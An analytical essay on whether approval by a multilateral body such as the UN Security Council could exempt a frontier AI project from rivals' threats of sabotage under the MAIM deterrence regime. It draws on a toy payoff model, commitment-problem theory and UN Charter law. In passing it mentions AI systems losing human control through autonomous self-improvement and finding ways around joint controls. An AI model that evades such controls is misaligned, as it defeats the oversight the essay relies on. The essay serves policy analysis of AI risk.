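# Multilateral authorization of frontier AI projects and exemption from deterrent threats

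## What rivals threaten, and what an authorization would exempt

Multilateral authorization of a frontier AI project would be permission from a body of several states, given under agreed rules, for a named project or class of projects to go ahead. A frontier AI project is an effort to build AI systems at or beyond the most capable that exist. No body has ever given such permission. Some strategists expect states to threaten sabotage against any rival that comes close to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If they are right, a government that wants to build such a system has a reason to seek authorization, since it might persuade rivals to stop threatening the project. Exemption means that rivals stop threatening the authorized project.

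A rival here is a state that can disable the project and has reason to fear its success. The definition is narrow because, although many governments may dislike a foreign AI programme, only a few could stop it. An authorization that satisfied every government except those few would leave the project under the same threats.

### Why a rival would threaten sabotage

The best-known account of the threat is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. They describe a regime of deterrent threats that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, states declare or imply that they are ready to disable a rival's AI project if it goes too far. Any state that tries to gain sole dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt before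 it succeeds.

The argument is a dilemma. Suppose first that the builder keeps control of its superintelligence. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the original paper, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) worry less about any particular weapon than about one state's ability to develop and field new weapons faster than anyone else, perhaps including some that undermine nuclear deterrence. Promises of peaceful use would not help much, because everyone knows that the state making them will later be strong enough to break them. This is known as the commitment problem. In their example, Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance.

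If the builder instead loses control, every state is in danger, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect even allies to be alarmed. They think the most likely route to either outcome is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research fully autonomously and design their own successors with very little human supervision.

When a project seeks approval, evidence that it is safe addresses only rivals' fear of lost control. Such evidence may even increase their fear of domination, because a system that reliably obeys its owner gives that owner more power than an unreliable one would.

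A reply beneath Wildeford and Delaney's critical essay, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, defends the paper by arguing that the size of the lead matters more than the level of the technology. If the United States and China were confident of staying close together throughout, neither would have much reason to attack. But a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into a very large gap in capability. On this view, even stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, counts as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap.

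The paper describes an escalation ladder that begins with espionage, to learn what the rival is doing, and rises through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical strikes on AI infrastructure. At the top are wider hostilities against assets unrelated to AI. *Refining MAIM*, an essay in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute series whose pieces represent only their authors' views, gives two reasons for escalating in steps. The target gets a chance to back down, and a state that is unsure whether milder measures work has to try them to learn whether it needs harsher ones. The essay also notes that the top of the ladder involves a different kind of deterrence. Sabotaging the project is deterrence by denial, which makes the project likely to fail, while attacking unrelated assets is deterrence by punishment, which leaves the builder worse off even if the project succeeds. Punishment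 carries the greater risk of uncontrolled escalation.

An exemption would therefore have to specify which hostile acts it covers. Rivals are unlikely to give up espionage, and banning it would remove one of their ways of checking that the project kept to its terms. The plausible version covers acts that disable the project, from covert sabotage to more severe attacks, but still allows observation. Theft of model weights is hard to classify because it looks like espionage while it is happening but has an effect like sabotage afterwards.

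Comparing MAIM with nuclear deterrence can mislead, because under mutual assured destruction a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM it threatens to act first. Hendrycks and Khoja liken MAIM's threat to American preemption of Iran's nuclear efforts. This difference helps the case for exemption, since a state that threatens a kind of project can withdraw the threat for one project of that kind, whereas a threat to answer a nuclear attack leaves no obvious room for exceptions.

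### Which projects the threat covers

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang ask states to distinguish destabilizing AI projects from acceptable use, so that data centres that merely run consumer services are not threatened or sabotaged. A destabilizing project is one that rivals believe could give its owner dominance over them or escape human control. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to help states tell the two apart, because it gives them leverage to demand inspections instead of relying on spying alone. Hendrycks has given thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research as an example of a red line. He expects such an effort to last months and to be visible enough to disrupt.

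The MIRI essay argues that this is circular. A rival needs transparency to know whether the builder has crossed the line, but to get that transparency it must first make a credible threat about the same line. It could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to dangerous AI, but states have good reason to resist such blackmail. The line is also hard to draw. Frontier models improve broadly, so a company that trains the best available programming model has probably also made a model that is better at AI research, and developers can extend a model's abilities after training in ways they did not foresee.

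Authorization could break the circle, because a builder that applied for approval would have to open its project to inspectors, and rivals would get their information by consent. The line would be no clearer, but several states would decide together and in advance what counts as too far, whereas under MAIM each rival would judge alone, probably during a crisis.

The paper opposes projects that aim at a monopoly, mainly the proposed American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. It argues that satellites could easily observe such a facility, that rivals could attack it, and that China would not wait quietly for the result. It treats a "CERN for AI", an international consortium modelled on the European physics laboratory, as a variant of the same monopoly strategy. It compares this idea with the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, and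 notes that it has attracted less interest from policymakers. But the paper's argument is almost entirely about the national version. It depends on the claim that rivals will not accept a lasting imbalance, which is much weaker when the rival is a member of the consortium.

The paper's conclusion does discuss joint supervision. The authors hope that AI will make states richer, that leaders will see more to gain from trade with one another, and that détente will follow. They write that a slow intelligence recursion could then go ahead under multilateral supervision, with little tolerance for risk and a negotiated sharing of the benefits, and could eventually produce superintelligence. This is the closest the paper comes to multilateral authorization, but it names no supervising body or voting rule. Because the supervised project comes after détente, expecting authorization to remove threats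 while the rivalry is still intense goes beyond what the authors propose.

### Whether the threats are credible

An exemption from a threat is worth little if no rival would ever carry the threat out, and several analysts doubt that these threats would work. The earliest detailed criticism came from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in March 2025, shortly after the proposal appeared. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also argued that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Mazarr later restated these objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path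 to Superintelligence*. Rehman and colleagues also pointed out that a state that halts its own programme loses roughly what it would lose to sabotage, so the threat gives it little reason to stop.

Wildeford and Delaney add that a state might deter its rival from sabotage by threatening to retaliate. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Governments also regard training an AI system as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre as an outrage, and MAIM depends on that attitude changing.

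The MIRI essay argues that sabotage mostly delays a project, because developers can go back to an earlier version of a model and carry on. In the tabletop exercises its author had seen, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept going at a slower pace. This result fits the technical argument, but the sample is small, as the essay acknowledges, and players in an exercise may not act as governments would.

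Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier development is more vulnerable than the critics think. It needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to bury easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. Protecting all of this would take time that a racing state does not want to lose. They deny that deterrence needs precise red lines, since the United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test this. They attribute the danger of escalation to the race for superintelligence and say it would exist even if no one had proposed MAIM.

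The reply gives good grounds for thinking that a capable state could badly damage a rival's project, but it does not show that a determined government would stop. It partly concedes this when it argues that the threat is useful even against a state that races at all costs, because the threat slows that state down and exposes its intentions. A builder would still benefit from an exemption, which would spare it the delay, the cost of hardened facilities, and the risk that a sabotage campaign escalates. But there is a limit to what a builder would give up in return, because a government that expects to lose a few months will not hand over control of its project to avoid that loss.

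An exemption may also become less valuable over time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a deterrence regime is likely to be temporary, since chips and algorithms keep improving. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves hope only that MAIM will hold for some years, until states can move to a deterrence regime that they can verify. An authorization negotiated after the threats had faded might give the builder legitimacy, but it would exempt the builder from very little.

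Some critics would rather drop the threats altogether. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to preempt each other's AI progress, and that both make their societies and AI infrastructure harder to disrupt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience. Mazarr's mutual pledge would in effect exempt every project on both sides, with no approval needed, but Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little to rely on promises alone. Authorization would exempt only projects that met agreed conditions, and those conditions might make the promise believable.

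### Permission, and the facts behind it

Authorization is a permission, whereas certification is a finding of fact about what a project does. Inspectors might certify, for instance, that a training run stayed within an agreed size or that no fully automated AI research is under way. Nuclear safeguards are a familiar form of certification, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects and accounts for nuclear material to check that it stays in peaceful use. Even when its inspectors report that all the material is accounted for, other governments may go on objecting to a reactor.

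Inspection and authorization can occur separately. Inspectors might confirm every claim a company makes about a system that no international body has authorized, and a council might authorize a project for political reasons without inspecting it. Rivals would have grounds for suspicion in both cases, since the uninspected project may be hiding something and the unauthorized one may be as powerful as its owner says.

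That last worry is harder to remove. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of devices in AI chips that would prove or enforce compliance with agreed rules, fears about the balance of power could remain even if an agreement solved the other dangers of AI, including loss of control. States would want assurance that nobody's AI programme will upset that balance. An authorization could include terms to protect it, such as limits on use or a share in the results, and certification would then be used to check that the builder kept to them.

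Whether an authorized project is exempt from threats depends on what rivals do after the vote. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an op-ed setting out MAIM, urges the United States to make clear that any destabilizing project by a rival will provoke retaliation. A government that had followed this advice would have to announce an exception for the authorized project, then ensure that its own military and intelligence services respect it.

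Three kinds of body might authorize a project. The UN Security Council can bind all UN members, but any one of its five permanent members can veto a decision. A treaty organization would consist of the states that chose to join, and its founders would design its voting rules and inspection system. A consortium would build the AI system itself, so its members would approve the project by taking part in it.

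Whichever body acts has to decide whether to grant an exclusive mandate, which authorizes one project and bans all others of its kind, or a licence, which authorizes one national project among several under the same conditions. The research organisation Forethought leans towards exclusivity. Its paper *An international project to develop AGI* argues that most of the expected gain depends on a monopoly, in law or in practice, over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches human abilities across most tasks. The proposal also requires safeguards against dictatorship in the leading country.

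Members may be able to refuse an application by veto or, in many voting systems, through a blocking minority, a group of votes too small to pass a decision but large enough to stop it. A rival that can block an application has less need to sabotage the project, but it may also block projects that threaten nobody.

States outside the body need a reason to respect its decision. Forethought says they should benefit from the arrangement, especially if they could steal model weights or cut corners on safety to keep up. Otherwise they have a strong incentive to steal, race and engage in brinkmanship.

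Finally, an authorization needs a way to end. The body could withdraw it after a breach, let it expire on a fixed date, or attach a snapback, a clause that automatically restores earlier restrictions unless the body votes to keep them lifted. Rivals will not call off their saboteurs unless they have some way to get the authorization revoked, but if it can lapse over a minor dispute, no government will stake its largest technical project on it.

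## How approval could change a rival's decision

A rival that has threatened a project must eventually decide whether to carry out the threat. Authorization can exempt the project only by changing that decision. A rough model of the rival's choice can help show which terms would matter most.

### A model of the threat

Suppose that a rival sees two ways in which a foreign project could hurt it. With probability q the project gives its owner dominance, which costs the rival L. With probability r the owner loses control of the system, which costs the rival K. If the rival does nothing, it can expect to lose qL + rK. Sabotage works with probability s and, when it works, prevents both losses. It also has a cost, C, which the rival pays whether or not the sabotage works, and which includes retaliation, the danger of a wider war and diplomatic damage. Attacking therefore pays only if

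s(qL + rK) > C.

A rival's threat is credible if the rival would gain by carrying it out. Otherwise the rival is bluffing, and a builder that knows this can ignore the threat.

The following numbers are invented. Let s be 0.5, q 0.3, r 0.1, L and K 100 each, and C 15. The rival expects to lose 30 through dominance and 10 through lost control. An attack has an even chance of preventing these losses, so it is worth 20 to the rival. This exceeds the cost of 15, so the threat is credible. The table shows how different approval terms would change this result, first if the cost of attacking stays at 15 and then if the project's legal status raises it to 18.

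| Terms of the authorization | Changed numbers | Value of attacking | C = 15 | C = 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond legal status | None | 20 | Credible | Credible |
| Guaranteed access, fully believed | L = 50 | 12.5 | Not credible | Not credible |
| Guaranteed access, believed at even odds | L = 75 | 16.25 | Credible | Not credible |
| Safety conditions that halve the risk of lost control | r = 0.05 | 17.5 | Credible | Not credible |
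| Safety conditions that turn all of that risk into a chance of dominance | r = 0, q = 0.4 | 20 | Credible | Credible |

Legal status alone does not change the rival's decision here, while guaranteed access to the finished system removes the threat by halving L. The third row is probably the most realistic, since a rival will rarely believe such a guarantee completely. If the builder has an even chance of keeping its word, the rival keeps the threat when C is 15 but drops it when C is 18. More generally, if t is the chance that the builder keeps the guarantee, attacking is worth 20 − 7.5t. The rival drops the threat only if t is above two-thirds when C is 15, but a little over a quarter is enough when C is 18. So although legal status does not remove the threat alone, it greatly reduces how much the rival must trust the guarantee before dropping the threat.

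Among other simplifications, the model assumes that successful sabotage ends the project, whereas many critics of MAIM expect only a delay. If a successful attack prevented only half of the loss, it would be worth 10 in the first row, and the threat would fail even without authorization. A real government would also not know these numbers. Its intelligence service and foreign ministry might disagree about q by a factor of three, and an authorization that satisfied one might leave the other in favour of attacking.

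### What the terms would have to change

Shared benefits lower L, the rival's loss if the project succeeds. They could include use of the system, a share of the income or a say in how the owner deploys it. But L has an economic part and a security part, and money mainly reduces the economic part. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a "strategic monopoly" in which one state overturns the nuclear balance and its rivals' fate depends on its will. A subscription to the system will not halve L for a rival that fears this. Halving L would require access that also protects the rival's defences, and the builder's own military would probably object.

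Benefits that a rival receives while the project is still running also raise C, because disabling the project would cut off the rival's own supply. This effect lasts only while the rival expects the supply to continue. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, report a similar finding from research on trade: economic exchange may reinforce peace only when states do not fear that their partners will cut them off.

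Safety conditions lower r, the risk of lost control. A body might, for example, require tests before each training run or forbid AI research without human supervision. In the table, halving r does not change the rival's decision unless the cost of attacking also rises. In the last row, r falls to zero, but q rises from 0.3 to 0.4 because better control gives the owner more power, so the rival is as worried as before. Safety conditions help with exemption only if something else prevents the owner from using a reliable system to dominate.

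Legal status raises C. A state that attacks an authorized project might face condemnation, sanctions and the loss of allies, while the same attack on an unapproved project might bring only a dispute with its owner. These penalties depend on other governments knowing who carried out the attack. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which helps conceal many cyberattacks, and that some of these attacks can cripple a project "with minimal diplomatic fallout". If an attacker whom everyone can identify faces a legal penalty of 3, a covert attacker with a one in five chance of exposure faces an expected penalty of 0.6, which is too small to make up for a half-believed guarantee. Legal status should therefore deter missile strikes on data centres much more than covert cyberattacks on training runs.

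Authorization can also make an attack more attractive. Inspectors learn where a project keeps its chips and how it cools them, and a rival that obtains their findings has a better chance of disabling it. In the example, a fully believed guarantee lowers the value of attacking to 12.5, but the threat becomes credible again if inspection raises s from 0.5 to above 0.6. Approval may also strengthen the project if members contribute chips and staff and nobody sabotages it. With L halved but q raised from 0.3 to 0.5, attacking is worth 17.5. A body that grants approval would want to know whether its terms make dominance more likely.

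### Why an international body's approval might matter

No world police force would punish an attack on an authorized project, so any increase in C has to come from the reaction of other governments and their publics. Political scientists have studied the source of this reaction mainly through the UN Security Council's approval of military force.

One explanation is legitimacy, which Ian Hurd defines as an actor's belief that it ought to obey a rule or institution. Binder and Heupel (2015) draw on Hurd's work in *The Legitimacy of the UN Security Council*, where they call legitimacy crucial for any political institution. In other work, on how states defend and attack the Council's standing, they write that the Council can bind states and authorize force but has no independent means of enforcing its decisions. It relies on governments that accept its authority. A rival that accepted this authority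 would hesitate to attack an authorized project even if no one else was likely to respond. It seems unwise to count on such restraint from a government that believes its survival is at stake.

Voeten (2005), in *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize*, observes that since at least the Gulf War of 1991, states have behaved as if failing to win the Council's approval for force would harm them. He is sceptical of explanations that rest on law or morality. He argues instead that the Council's decisions serve as focal points, which are public signals that let governments coordinate without a separate agreement. Many states may want to resist a great power that goes too far, but none wants to do it alone, and a Council decision gives them a common idea of where the limit lies. Similarly, if an AI project had been approved, a government that would not sanction a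 saboteur by itself might do so if it expected many others to join. This requires only that governments expect one another to treat the approval as a limit, so it could deter even a rival that does not respect the approving body.

Thompson (2006) argues in *Coercion Through IOs* that approval by a neutral organization gives information to two audiences. Foreign leaders want to know what a powerful state intends. A state that works through such an organization gives up freedom of action, has to bargain with the members, waits for their decision and exposes itself to scrutiny afterwards. A state with aggressive aims would be unwilling to accept these burdens, so accepting them is evidence of limited aims. Foreign publics know less and use the endorsement as a shortcut for judging whether the policy is justified. In a January 2003 poll, two-thirds of Canadians said they would believe the UN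 over the Bush administration if the two disagreed about Iraq's weapons.

Thompson's main case is the Gulf War, in which the United States used force only after twelve Security Council resolutions. Almost forty countries sent military or medical personnel. Germany and Japan, which he says are among the states that will not intervene without an international mandate, together contributed over $16 billion. Some of this support would surely have come without the resolutions, since Iraq had invaded a neighbour, but it gives an idea of how much third countries can raise or lower the cost of a policy.

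For AI, Thompson's theory may be more relevant to L than to C. The builder resembles the theory's powerful state, and its rivals resemble the leaders who worry about that state's ambitions. A builder that accepts delay, scrutiny and limits on its freedom reveals something about how it intends to use the system, and a rival may then expect to lose less from the builder's success. The analogy is imperfect because Thompson's worried leaders are bystanders, while a rival would be the state with most to lose. His theory also implies that the body's membership matters a great deal. Approval by like-minded states conveys little, because they would have agreed with the builder anyway, so a vote by its close allies would do little to reassure a rival.

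*The United Nations Security Council and the Rally 'Round the Flag Effect* (Chapman and Reiter, 2004) examines how public support for the American president rose during militarized disputes from 1945 to 2001. When the Security Council supported a proposed use of force, the president's approval rating rose by up to 9 points more than it did otherwise, after controlling for other influences. Other UN actions and the decisions of regional security organizations had no significant effect. If the same holds for AI, a new treaty organization could not assume that voters would care about its approval, at least in its early years. The study covers only American opinion, so it does not measure how much support a Chinese or Russian leader would lose at home by defying an international body.

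All four accounts concern approval of force, and applying them to approval of a technology project is an inference. In the cases examined by Thompson and by Chapman and Reiter, the Council made an attack politically easier by approving the attacker. An authorization would approve the target, in the hope of making an attack politically harder. The two effects may differ greatly in size. Voters and foreign leaders who accept an approved war will not necessarily be outraged by unapproved sabotage of a computing facility, especially if nobody dies.

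The research applies more directly to a project that seeks approval and fails to get it. If an international body refused a project, and especially if it condemned it, a saboteur could expect more sympathy abroad, so C would fall. If a project poses less danger, so that attacking it is worth only 13, the rival leaves it alone when C is 15, but the threat becomes credible if refusal lowers C to 12. A builder that expects to lose the vote may therefore be safer not applying.

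### The commitment problem

All these terms depend on the builder keeping them after the project has succeeded, so they run into the commitment problem. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when war is costly and a settlement would leave both sides better off. One of his answers is that, with no authority above them, states may be unable to trust each other to uphold a settlement that both prefer to war. He gives the example of two gunslingers in a town with no sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would like best of all to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings normally encourage cooperation because a cheat faces retaliation later, but a gunslinger who has been killed cannot retaliate. A state that expects a rival's superintelligence to end its independence is in much the same position, so the builder's record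 of keeping smaller promises gives it little reassurance.

Fearon also argues that no peaceful outcome is self-enforcing if attacking rather than defending raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as shares of what is at stake. Legal penalties help by adding to those costs. But if the first move decided the outcome, the increase would approach its maximum of 1, and few penalties could match it.

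In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) shows that the difficulty lies in changes of power. His basic model has two states dividing a territory worth 1. If they fight, state A takes all of it with probability p, and the war destroys a fraction d of its value, so A can expect p(1 − d) from fighting. State B can avoid war by offering A exactly this amount. B then gets d more than it could expect from war, because the value that fighting would have destroyed is preserved. As long as both states know the facts and power stays the same, such a deal always exists.

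A large, rapid shift in power can rule out a peaceful settlement. To avoid war, the side that is weak now must promise its stronger opponent at least as much, year after year, as the opponent could secure by fighting today. Powell concludes that if the shift is large and fast enough, the weak side is certain to want to break that promise once it becomes strong. The opponent foresees this and fights while it is still stronger.

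Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the rival would win a conflict today with probability 0.6, and that the conflict would destroy a fifth of the value at stake, which is 1 a year for ten years. If the rival fights now, it can expect 0.48 a year, or 4.8 in all. If it waits a year while the builder finishes its system, its chance of winning drops to 0.05, and from then on it can extract only 0.04 a year. Even if the builder hands over everything in the first year, the rival ends up with only 1.36. The builder cannot hand over enough before the shift to make waiting worthwhile, and the rival has no reason to believe a promise to hand over more afterward.

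In the earlier model, this argument affects t, the chance that the builder keeps its guarantee of access. The guarantee matters to the rival only if the project brings dominance, so the rival has to estimate t for a builder that nobody can force to keep its word. A government that keeps nine out of ten promises in ordinary diplomacy may deserve a much lower figure here. As the advantage from the system grows, the guarantee has to cover more and the rival has less reason to believe it.

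Powell also covers bargaining over things that affect future bargaining power, such as Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis of 1938. Conceding them strengthens the other side and leads to further demands. Exemption is a similar concession because when a rival drops its threats, the project advances faster and the rival's future threats become less effective. The rival must therefore consider what terms the builder will ask for later.

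More transparency does not necessarily help. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight as it learned more about Hitler, because it grew confident that it faced an adversary it would not accommodate. Similarly, inspectors might reassure a rival that a project is further from superintelligence than the rival feared, or they might confirm that the project is close, which would make an attack more likely. Inspection addresses Fearon's first cause of war but not the other.

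International organizations do not normally solve this problem either. Thompson argues convincingly that they convey information, but he writes that they typically cannot hold a powerful state to a commitment, though they give it more reason to keep one. His example is the American decision to stop seeking UN approval before the 2003 Iraq war. An owner of superintelligence would presumably find it even easier to abandon a commitment.

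The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to AI. It predicts that both mechanisms, and commitment problems in particular, will contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state approaches superintelligence. The theory does not make such a war inevitable, because C may still be too high. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it did not do so. Large and rapid shifts in economic power have also been exceedingly rare, according to Monteiro and Debs, so there are few historical cases that show what states do when they expect one. Because of the commitment problem, a promise of good behaviour after success cannot be the main thing a rival gets in return for exemption.

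### Joint control and gradual release

One reply is that the builder should never have sole control. Under joint control, the rival, or a body it trusts, would hold something the system needs to run, such as part of the model weights or authority over some of the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues briefly mention a version of this when they list joint off-switches among the ways to make MAIM more stable. Joint control is meant to reduce q, the chance that one state becomes dominant, so it does not depend on what the owner promises to do with dominance. In the first example, with C at 15, the rival drops its threat if joint control reduces q from 0.3 to 0.2 or less. Joint control also lets the rival wait. Without a share in control, a rival has to attack before the system is finished, based on a forecast, because afterwards it will be too late.

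To achieve this, joint control would have to keep working after the project succeeded. It would have to prevent the owner from copying the weights and running them elsewhere, or from using what its engineers had learned to build a second system alone. The controls would also have to withstand the system itself, which might be better than any human at finding ways around them. And they must not be too expensive for the rival to maintain. Powell describes a separate route to war, in which a state attacks because the long-term cost of deterring a threat is higher than the expected cost of eliminating it. A rival that had to keep thousands of people on permanent watch over a foreign project might eventually decide to attack for the same reason.

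The builder would also have to agree. It is unlikely to do so if it expects sabotage to delay it by only a few months, unless it had little interest in dominance to begin with.

The other reply is to release capability gradually, so that power shifts in small steps and the rival receives its share at each step before the next one begins. Powell's argument supports this, since a shift in power prevents a settlement when it is both large and rapid. In the ten-year example, suppose that the rival's chance of winning falls by five percentage points a year instead of collapsing at once. The builder can then compensate the rival for each year's loss within the same year, and the rival never has to rely on a distant promise. In the first year, the builder can compensate for a fall of at most about seven points.

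Gradual release would have to keep every step below a limit of this kind, which would be hard because nobody can measure the balance of power so finely and capabilities may arrive in jumps. Fast AI research would make it harder still. Hendrycks and colleagues calculate that if fully autonomous AI research made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into one year. Ten years of tolerable five-point shifts would then happen in one year, far more than the builder could compensate for. The builder would have to hold its own research to the agreed pace, and rivals would need to detect a secret step early enough to respond. They would also need a way to stop the next step if they did not receive their share of the last one. If the builder alone controlled the schedule, rivals would have to rely on its promise to follow it, so gradual release depends on at least some joint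 control from the beginning.

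## A mandate from the UN Security Council

A rival would more readily believe a builder's promises if a body with authority over both states backed them. The UN Security Council comes closer to this than any other body, because its decisions can bind all UN members, including those that had no vote in them. It has five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) and ten that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms.

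### What the Charter already forbids

The UN Charter gives AI projects some protection even without an authorization. Article 2(4) forbids the threat or use of force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. A missile strike on a data centre would normally break this rule, and openly threatening one might too, since the International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that threatening force is illegal when using it would be. The most severe steps on MAIM's escalation ladder are therefore probably unlawful today, but strategists expect states to take them anyway.

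The law is less clear on less severe actions. Lawyers disagree about whether a cyberattack counts as force if it ruins a training run but breaks no equipment and injures nobody. Many judge such operations by their scale and effects, and corrupting a few model weights might not qualify as force. International law has no general ban on espionage.

Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments extend this to an imminent attack, but a training run that might produce a dangerous system in several months is hard to describe as one. The Council took a strict view in Resolution 487 of 1981, which condemned Israel's strike on an Iraqi reactor.

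Under Article 51, the right of self-defence lasts until the Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace. A builder with a mandate could argue that the Council has done so and that its rivals can no longer invoke self-defence. A rival that expected to lose its independence would reply that a mandate with that result had not maintained peace. No court is likely to settle the argument before the training run ends.

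### The powers a mandate would use

The Council's strongest powers are in Chapter VII of the Charter. To use them it must first determine, under Article 39, that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then impose measures short of force under Article 41, such as cutting trade or communications, or turn to military action under Article 42. It has no army, so in practice it authorizes willing states to act.

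Article 25 of the UN Charter obliges members to carry out the Security Council's decisions, and Article 103 gives their Charter obligations priority over their other treaties. In 1992, Libya invoked an aviation treaty against the Council's demand that it surrender the suspects in the Lockerbie bombing. The International Court of Justice relied on both articles when it declined to protect Libya's claimed treaty rights while the case went on. A Council decision on AI could likewise override a trade agreement or a licence from a treaty organization with fewer members.

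These obligations fall on states, which would have to impose them on companies through national law, and courts may strike those laws down. The European Union froze a Saudi businessman's assets on the Security Council's instructions, but in 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the measure because it violated his rights. A company ordered to shut down its main product would surely sue too.

The Council has wide discretion over what counts as a threat to the peace under Article 39 of the UN Charter, and in 2014 it applied the term to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. *Aware but Unwired*, from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, lists the meaning of AI for Article 39 among the questions that remain underdeveloped. According to the centre's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France argued at a Council meeting in September 2026 that AI makes cyber,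 biological and chemical expertise, which has both peaceful and harmful uses, more accessible, which would bring AI within the Council's remit.

This argument covers misuse but not a rival's fear that the builder will succeed and dominate everyone else. To call that prospect a threat to the peace, the Council would have to describe the builder's lead as the danger, and a builder with a permanent seat would veto such a resolution.

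### Three possible resolutions

The mildest mandate would welcome a project and encourage states to cooperate with it. It would need no finding under Article 39 and would create no new duty. Its value would be political. It would serve as one of Voeten's focal points for governments deciding how to respond to a saboteur, and it would show that no permanent member objected strongly enough to veto it. The International Court of Justice held in a 1971 opinion on Namibia that whether a resolution binds states depends on its language and circumstances, and "welcomes" is much weaker than "decides".

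The Council could go further and adopt a protective mandate under Chapter VII, requiring all states not to disable or damage the project as long as inspectors confirm that it is keeping to its terms. This would add little to existing law on missile strikes, but it would settle doubt about whether cyberattacks are lawful, since sabotage would breach a binding decision even if it did not amount to a use of force. The mandate could also require states to stop groups on their territory from attacking the project.

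The drafters would have to define "interference" carefully. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and a loosely worded ban might make such restrictions illegal if the authorized project were Chinese. The drafters would also need to allow observation.

An exclusive mandate would protect one project and require every state to prevent others of its kind on its territory. Under Article 41 the Council could cut off chips to a state that refused, and under Article 42 it could authorize an attack on an unauthorized data centre. The mandate would thus keep the threat of sabotage in place for every other project, with the Council's approval. It would also make the authorized project more dangerous to a rival, because the ban removes competitors that might have kept the project's owner in check. In the earlier model, this raises q, the chance that the owner becomes dominant.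 A rival would therefore want much more in return for accepting an exclusive mandate than for accepting a protective one.

### Resolution 1540 and the Council as lawmaker

For most of its history, the Council responded to specific crises. An exclusive mandate would instead set a general rule for all states with no obvious end date, a practice critics call legislation. The Council did something similar in 2001, when it ordered all states to suppress the financing of terrorism. The closest precedent for controlling a technology is Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted unanimously under Chapter VII in April 2004, soon after the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network for selling nuclear technology was exposed.

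Resolution 1540 requires every state to adopt and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires states to control related materials and exports. Its sponsors argued that existing treaties dealt mainly with governments, and that negotiating a new treaty would take too long when terrorists might be looking for weapons.

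Several states shared the aim but objected to the method. Pakistan, then an elected member of the Council, questioned whether fifteen states should prescribe laws for all the others. India, which was not a member, also objected to the Council taking on legislative powers. Pakistan voted in favour after the sponsors made concessions. The text states that it does not alter rights and obligations under the main weapons treaties, and the sponsors assured other governments that it did not authorize force against states that failed to comply.

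On the narrow legal question, this precedent supports an exclusive mandate. The Council has imposed a general duty to regulate a dangerous technology, states have largely accepted that duty, and the Council has renewed the committee that oversees it, most recently until 2032. The structure would also suit AI, because most frontier projects belong to companies, which are non-state actors. A resolution could require each government to stop companies on its territory from training systems above an agreed size.

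The politics are much less encouraging. Resolution 1540 shows that the Council can legislate when the burden falls mainly on people whom no government wants to protect. The permanent members gave up nothing they valued, since all five kept their own nuclear weapons and none wanted private groups to have them. An exclusive mandate would close the leading AI laboratories of every country but one, or of every country outside a joint project. Few governments defended a private right to build nerve gas, but many regard advanced AI as a source of income and military strength. The concessions that won votes in 2004 would also be hard to repeat, because a ban that left existing rights untouched and had no means of enforcement would not remove the competing projects.

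### The veto

Under Article 27(3), a decision on anything other than procedure needs nine of fifteen votes, including the "concurring votes" of the permanent members. In practice, a permanent member can abstain without blocking a decision, but a vote against it is a veto. The United States and China are the most likely to build superintelligence, and each is the other's strongest rival. Russia also has the means to sabotage a foreign project and reason to fear one. All three are permanent members, so any of them can veto a mandate, whoever applies for it.

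The Security Council cannot approve an American project unless China and Russia allow it, and they would presumably use their votes to obtain terms first. By Thompson's reasoning, a mandate would therefore be good evidence that, on the day of the vote, the strongest rivals preferred the project on those terms to their alternatives.

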